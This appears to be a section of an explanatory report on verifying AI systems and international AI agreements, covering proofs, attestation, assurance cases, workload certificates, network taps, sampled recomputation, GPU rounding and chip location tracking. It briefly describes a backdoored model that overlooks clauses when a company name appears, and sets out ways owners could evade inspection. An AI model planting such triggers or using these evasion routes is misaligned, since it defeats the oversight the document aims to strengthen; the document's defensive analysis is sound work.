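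Nobody knows how to write "good legal advice" as a formula for a proof checker, so a proof can't show that a model gives it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because a model with a fixed limit on the length of its answers always finishes. An audit can't show that the advice is good either, because nobody can read weights as they would read source code. Publishing a model's training data and training code would show where the weights came from, but an auditor still couldn't predict the model's answer to a new contract by reading the weights.

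A dishonest developer could train a model to overlook unfavourable clauses whenever a particular company's name appears in a contract. The weights would still match their published hash, and a transparency log would contain the right entry. Tests would reveal the problem only if they happened to include that name.

Identical weights can also behave differently with another system prompt, adapter or method of choosing tokens, so a safety test on one configuration is weak evidence of how a server with different settings will behave. If attestation evidence covers the settings as well as the weights, a customer can confirm that the tested model is the one answering the prompt. Without that evidence, a provider could publish excellent test results for one model and serve a cheaper one.

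### What a limited guarantee can rule out

Customers rarely need proof that a system is correct in every respect. A proof that the serving program has no memory bugs would have ruled out the 10:10 attack described earlier, even if it did not cover the quality of the model's answers. seL4's proof likewise rules out several classes of common programming error, including buffer overflows.

Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, support this view. Researchers spent about six years of processor time testing it with randomly generated programs. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested that they couldn't get to produce wrong code.

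Proof and attestation also complement each other. The xv6 theorem applies to one exact sequence of bytes and assumes that the machine starts with those bytes in memory. Measured boot can provide evidence for that assumption. A verifier that recognises the hash could then accept the build because somebody had proved a stated property of it, and not only because the vendor released it.

### Assurance cases

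Someone still has to combine proofs, tests, audits and attestation into a decision. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with an assurance case, a written argument that breaks a claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. For the law firm's claim that nobody else can read its prompts on a particular server, part of the case might be:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining assumption |
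|---|---|---|
| The server started the approved build | Attestation from a listed processor | Nobody has stolen the signing key |
| Attackers can't exploit a memory bug in the serving program | Proof about that exact build | The hardware behaves as the proof assumes |
| The program doesn't store or forward prompts | Source audit and reproducible build | The auditors didn't miss anything |
| Nobody has tampered with the memory modules | Physical inspection and seals | The inspectors were careful and honest |

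Writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to find. An excellent proof in the second row does not make up for a careless inspection in the fourth. If the firm is 95% confident in each of the four claims, and its doubts are independent, it should be only about 81% confident that all four are true.

A proof can contribute something that testing can't. Let $p$ be an assessor's confidence that a program has no faults of a certain kind, and let $\lambda$ be its failure rate if it does have them. The chance of running for $t$ hours without such a failure is then

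$$p + (1 - p)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

The second term shrinks with time, but the total never falls below $p$. An assessor who is 99% confident that the faults are absent can therefore expect at least a 99% chance of failure-free operation for any length of time. A month of successful tests provides little evidence about how the system will behave over the next ten years.

The result depends on whether the 99% is justified. An assessor can't read that number from a proof, because it has to allow for mistakes in the specification, the hardware model and the assessor's own judgement. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, treated the reliability of such assessments as a question needing study. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warned that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low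 accident rates are often wrong, even when done in good faith. The law firm should therefore treat its 81% as optimistic, and might reasonably keep its most sensitive contracts off the server.

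## Checking machines owned by the party under inspection

The law firm can keep its most sensitive contracts off a server it doesn't trust, but an inspector who has to find out what a rival country's data centre computes can't avoid relying on the machines there. Suppose two countries agree to test every large AI model for certain dangers before releasing it, and each sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Most of the inspectors' evidence would come from machines owned by the country under suspicion.

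Chip makers' threat models exclude attackers who can open the server, but an owner under inspection can open any server and practise on spare ones for years. Cheap physical attacks like TEE.fail and DDRop are therefore among the first an inspector should expect. A list of known processors helps less here, because the owner holds every machine on it. The inspector may also distrust the company that designed the chips. An inspector needs to know about everything the data centre ran, including jobs the owner did not declare, whereas a customer cares only about the server that handles its own data.

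Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

| Question | Main technical evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the declared jobs run as declared? | Signed logs and recomputation |
| Do the declared models follow the rules? | Safety tests on secured hardware |
| Did known data centres run anything else? | Network taps, power meters and accounts of GPU time |
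| Are there hidden data centres? | Records that follow each chip from the factory |

They consider only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, which would leave small users alone.

### Signed workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed statement from a chip about a job it ran, for example that it trained a certain model with certain code and data. In the design by Baker and colleagues, secure boot ensures that the cluster's processors and AI chips run approved system software, and that software keeps the record:

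1. When the owner loads a job, they declare whether it is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. They don't need to declare the code separately, because they have to load it anyway.
2. The system software examines the code and data to check the declaration.
3. It tests the model against the rules itself, or signs a log of the data for later testing.
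4. The inspector selects logged jobs and tests them inside a TEE or on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to guard.
5. The system software proves that the owner has handed over every certificate.

For the last step, each chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only the system software can change. If the chips report 5,000 certificates and the owner produces 4,990, the inspector knows that ten are missing. A nonce stops the owner from answering with an old count.

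Step 2 is much harder because the software can't treat whatever leaves the cluster after training as the model. An owner could disguise the weights as ordinary output. Baker and colleagues list this check among the unsolved research problems.

The approved software also has to stay in place the whole time. Otherwise, the owner could install other firmware at night, restore the approved version by morning, and still have a clean log. One proposed remedy is a hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware.

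### Clusters that mix honest and malicious chips

Baker and colleagues describe one way to evade their design. The owner builds a cluster in which only some chips run the logging software. Chips that don't run it can exchange data without recording it, or a CPU that doesn't run it can send unlogged instructions to a GPU that does. The certificates would still be genuine, but they would omit this activity.

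Each honest chip could refuse to work with a neighbour that doesn't present a certificate signed by the inspector's side. The cluster's main CPU could also list every chip in each workload certificate, which would reveal an added or missing chip. Encrypted links or repeated challenges would make it harder to swap a chip later. All of this assumes that the owner hasn't extracted a signing key.

An inspector who distrusts the designer could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer and use an electron microscope to compare each layer with the published design. This destroys the sampled chips, and someone still has to check that the published design contains no backdoor.

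Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips are strong enough for checking machines owned by the party under inspection, and flaws in hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This cost is a strong reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the chip.

### Which mechanisms are ready

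Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI, of which seven monitor, six verify and seven enforce. The ratings range from deployable now to speculative, and some mechanisms have different ratings for different versions. A selection:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Software-based location checks, chip registries, attestation with commercial TEEs |
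| Needs research and development | Operation counters on the chip, TEE evidence about workloads, proof of training, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments sign |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are mainly in the third row. Ansari cites an estimate that building mechanisms into chips would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely enough would take another four years. If work had begun when the taxonomy appeared in April 2026, they would be deployed widely enough between late 2031 and 2034.

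The ratings describe whether engineers can build something, not whether it would catch a cheat. Classifiers that recognise AI training from power use and network traffic have reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise the work. Nor has anyone published how often power monitoring misclassifies other heavy computing as AI training.

The low rating of TEEs is based partly on Ansari's claim that they can't cover several GPUs at once, which is out of date because commercial tools now can. The rating still seems right for inspections, given what owners can do with physical access.

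Ansari distinguishes between commercial evaders, well-funded groups, and states, and argues that protection against states can be imperfect as long as tampering leaves traces, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. One supporting argument is that even a state can't economically edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. This is persuasive for attacks that need a semiconductor laboratory, but less so for interposers, which a technician can fit in minutes.

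### Seals and enclosures

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of protective enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has opened it, which suits sites that inspectors can visit and rules that don't need instant enforcement. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the chip when it detects tampering. A design between the two derives a secret key from physical measurements of the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure also destroys the key. The enclosure could surround one chip, a tray of chips or a whole rack.

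The FlexHEG proposal, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), puts a second processor inside the case. This "guarantee processor" encrypts and signs data from the AI chip. If sensors detect an intrusion, both chips erase their secrets, including the key that signs claims. The response could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip permanently, but then a faulty sensor might destroy hardware worth $30,000.

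Ordinary maintenance can also break seals. Meta's Llama 3 training run had almost eight unexpected interruptions a day. If one in ten had required a technician to open a sealed case, inspectors would have had to account for about five broken seals a week. They would need to watch the repairs or reseal the machines themselves, so a large data centre might need inspectors living nearby.

### Network taps and accounts of GPU time

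A network tap copies traffic from a cable without relying on the computers at either end. Inside a cluster, a single server connection can carry 100 GB per second, enough to fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues propose recording only random samples. They say no one has yet worked out how to tell from those samples whether a cluster ran only the declared program.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the tap at the data centre's boundary instead. A device there hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspector. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without a processor, gives the owner a copy of that signal, so the owner can confirm that the device sends nothing else. Months later, the inspector can pick a hash and ask for the data behind it,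 and the owner can't substitute different data because it wouldn't match the hash.

With a network tap, neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied, which is an advantage over certificates. But the inspector has to be sure that the tapped cables are the only way for data to leave the building. Nobody has yet built and tested the complete device, and its designers acknowledge that some information could still leave hidden in permitted traffic. The tap also doesn't stop secret computation, though it makes the results harder to remove.

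To look for secret computation directly, an inspector can compare the work declared with the GPU time available. In the version by Baker and colleagues that counts hours,

$$\text{GPU-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per GPU-hour} \times u}$$

where $u$ is the share of peak speed the job achieved. If an owner claims that $u$ was 40% when it was really 50%, the declared work took only 80% of the claimed time, and a fifth of the GPU-hours were free for something else. Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, so the inspector needs a good independent estimate. Power meters can help, because a job that differs from the declared one may draw power in a different pattern.

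### Recomputing a random sample

Even a complete log may contain false entries. The inspector can check an entry by running the job again on the trusted cluster and comparing the results. There are far too many jobs to repeat, but a modest random sample can reveal widespread cheating. If a fraction $p$ of the logged jobs is false, the chance that $k$ random checks include at least one of them is

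$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With 1% of jobs false and 300 checks,

$$P = 1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

The number of checks an inspector needs barely depends on the total number of jobs, so 300 checks work about as well for 100,000 jobs as for 10 million. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inspector needs 3,200 checks to catch a 0.1% rate of false entries with about 96% probability.

The owner must commit to the records, for instance by handing over their hashes, before learning which ones the inspector will choose. The formula also assumes that every check of a false job exposes it. If a check works only half the time, 300 checks catch a cheat with 78% probability instead of 95%.

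This sampling can miss a rare but important violation. One forbidden training run might use 1% of a data centre's computing time but appear as a single entry among 10,000. Checking 300 entries would find it only 3% of the time. If the inspector instead chooses 300 GPU-hours at random and checks whichever job was running in each, the chance of finding it returns to 95%.

For a training run, the owner saves copies of the model along the way, and the inspector repeats a segment of the training between two neighbouring copies. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner could join parts of two different runs and present them as one. With 10,000 segments and a single join, 300 random checks would find it only 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Others check whether the starting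 weights and the order of the data were truly random, and whether the model shows signs of memorising the data it has just seen. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defences.

### Rounding errors and substituted models

Recomputation would be simple if an honest repeat always gave exactly the same numbers, but GPUs round their results. In a common 16-bit format, the only values near 65,504 are multiples of 32, so the order of addition changes the answer:

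$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 1, \qquad 65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 0$$

In the second sum, −65,503 can't be represented in the format, so it is rounded to −65,504. A GPU adds up long lists of products in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is handling. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short multiplication whose exact answer is 0.002. An A100 returns 0.0020, while an L40S returns 0.

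Most differences are far smaller. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared three types of NVIDIA GPU running a standard matrix library. Where two types disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. A tiny difference can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and that changes the rest of the answer. In one experiment cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the same prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, even though the software was set to choose the most likely token every time.

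An inspector who demands exact matches would therefore accuse honest owners, while one who accepts any similar answer might miss a different model. Karvonen and colleagues narrow the gap by having both sides use the same random seed, the number that determines the "random" choices among tokens. The inspector feeds the owner's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates, at each position,

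$$d = \text{score of the inspector's token} - \text{score of the owner's token}$$

$d$ is zero if both choose the same token, and small if rounding changed a close choice. A large $d$, or many moderate ones, suggests that the owner ran something else.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly that a model's weights had been compressed from 16 bits to 4. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one of the three models tested, the method couldn't reliably detect the smallest changes when honest results came from two types of GPU, but it could when the inspector used the same GPU type and software as the provider.

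The two sides must also agree on what counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues excluded one legitimate serving program from their main comparison for that model because its results differed about as much as those from the compressed working memory. *IMMACULATE* (2026) treats compression from 16 to 8 bits as an attack, along with cruder frauds such as replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one.

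Two other approaches are meant to remove the uncertainty: changing the software, or recording enough detail to reproduce the rounding. For the first, the GPU comparison above also tested new matrix routines, which gave identical bits on all three GPU types. For the second, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that unmodified serving software usually gives identical results if the inspector knows the GPU type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs and how many requests ran together. An emulator running on ordinary processors then reproduced every bit of the tested parts of a small language model for four GPU types. If the inspector requires an exact match, rounding differences can reveal the wrong GPU type or an undeclared extra request.

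Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical requests a day, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would occupy about three large server processors excluding the overhead of emulation, or at least 30 including it. With ten times as many requests and much longer texts, the estimate rises to several thousand processors. Both estimates are small compared with a large data centre.

The result covers inference on NVIDIA GPUs, and a few routines for compressed models still gave different answers on each run. Training is harder to reproduce because its software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. A perfect match shows only that the declared job gives the declared answer. A company that substitutes a cheaper model to save money gains nothing if it also has to run the expensive one, but a state hiding a military project may be willing to run both the declared job and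 the hidden one. The inspector therefore still has to account for the remaining GPU time.

### Chip location and the Chip Security Act

Some rules depend only on where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers can send them through other countries. A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and replies. If the reply takes time $t$, the chip's distance is at most

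$$d_{\max} = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km, which rules out Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away. A slow reply proves nothing, because the network may simply have been busy. Each millisecond of ordinary delay adds 150 km of uncertainty, so the method is better at telling countries apart when they are far from each other.

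Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers could be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. But the reply only shows where the signing key is, so a smuggler who had extracted the key could leave it on a cheap computer in Singapore while moving the GPU elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores identifying the GPU itself as part of the check.

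The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track where advanced AI chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip. "Attestation" here means a company's own statement, which is much weaker than cryptographic attestation.

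In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could do it. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this, and Foster said that nothing was in writing. The physics and the cost estimate support Foster's view that basic tracking is possible, but the industry is right that nobody has tested it at scale against determined smugglers.

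*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. By December 9, all three were in the House's final version, and Congress was expected to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would help officials find diverted chips, but a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing.

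### Secrecy, kill switches and undeclared chips

Owners object that inspection could expose their weights, code and customers' data. The main answer is a trusted cluster, whose computers the inspector supplies and guards. The owner controls everything that leaves the room, so the inspector might learn only whether a job passed. This protects the owner if the guards do their work well. Ansari still sees a basic tension between privacy and verification, because an inspector who learns less can check less.

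Governments that import chips also worry that hardware designed to stop working when it breaks a rule could be made to stop whenever a foreign government wants. In one proposal that Ansari describes, a GPU falls to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Supporters would require several governments to agree before anyone could withhold a licence, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the owner's chips grant the licences and the inspector can only watch. Certificates, taps and recomputation don't need an off-switch, so a treaty could leave it out.

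Evasion through undeclared chips is the hardest objection to answer, because checks inside a declared data centre can't reveal an undeclared one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count chips, compare their identifiers with a register and check whether a site's power use fits the declared number. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make advanced ones. For chips already sold, the register would have to start from incomplete records. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. A register that missed 1% of those would omit nearly 40,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.

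Finding secret data centres would probably depend on people. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues therefore add protected whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence to the technical checks. These human methods are available sooner, while an owner could probably get around the technical checks until much more research is done. But the success of the human methods depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal or frightened they are, which an inspector can't calculate.
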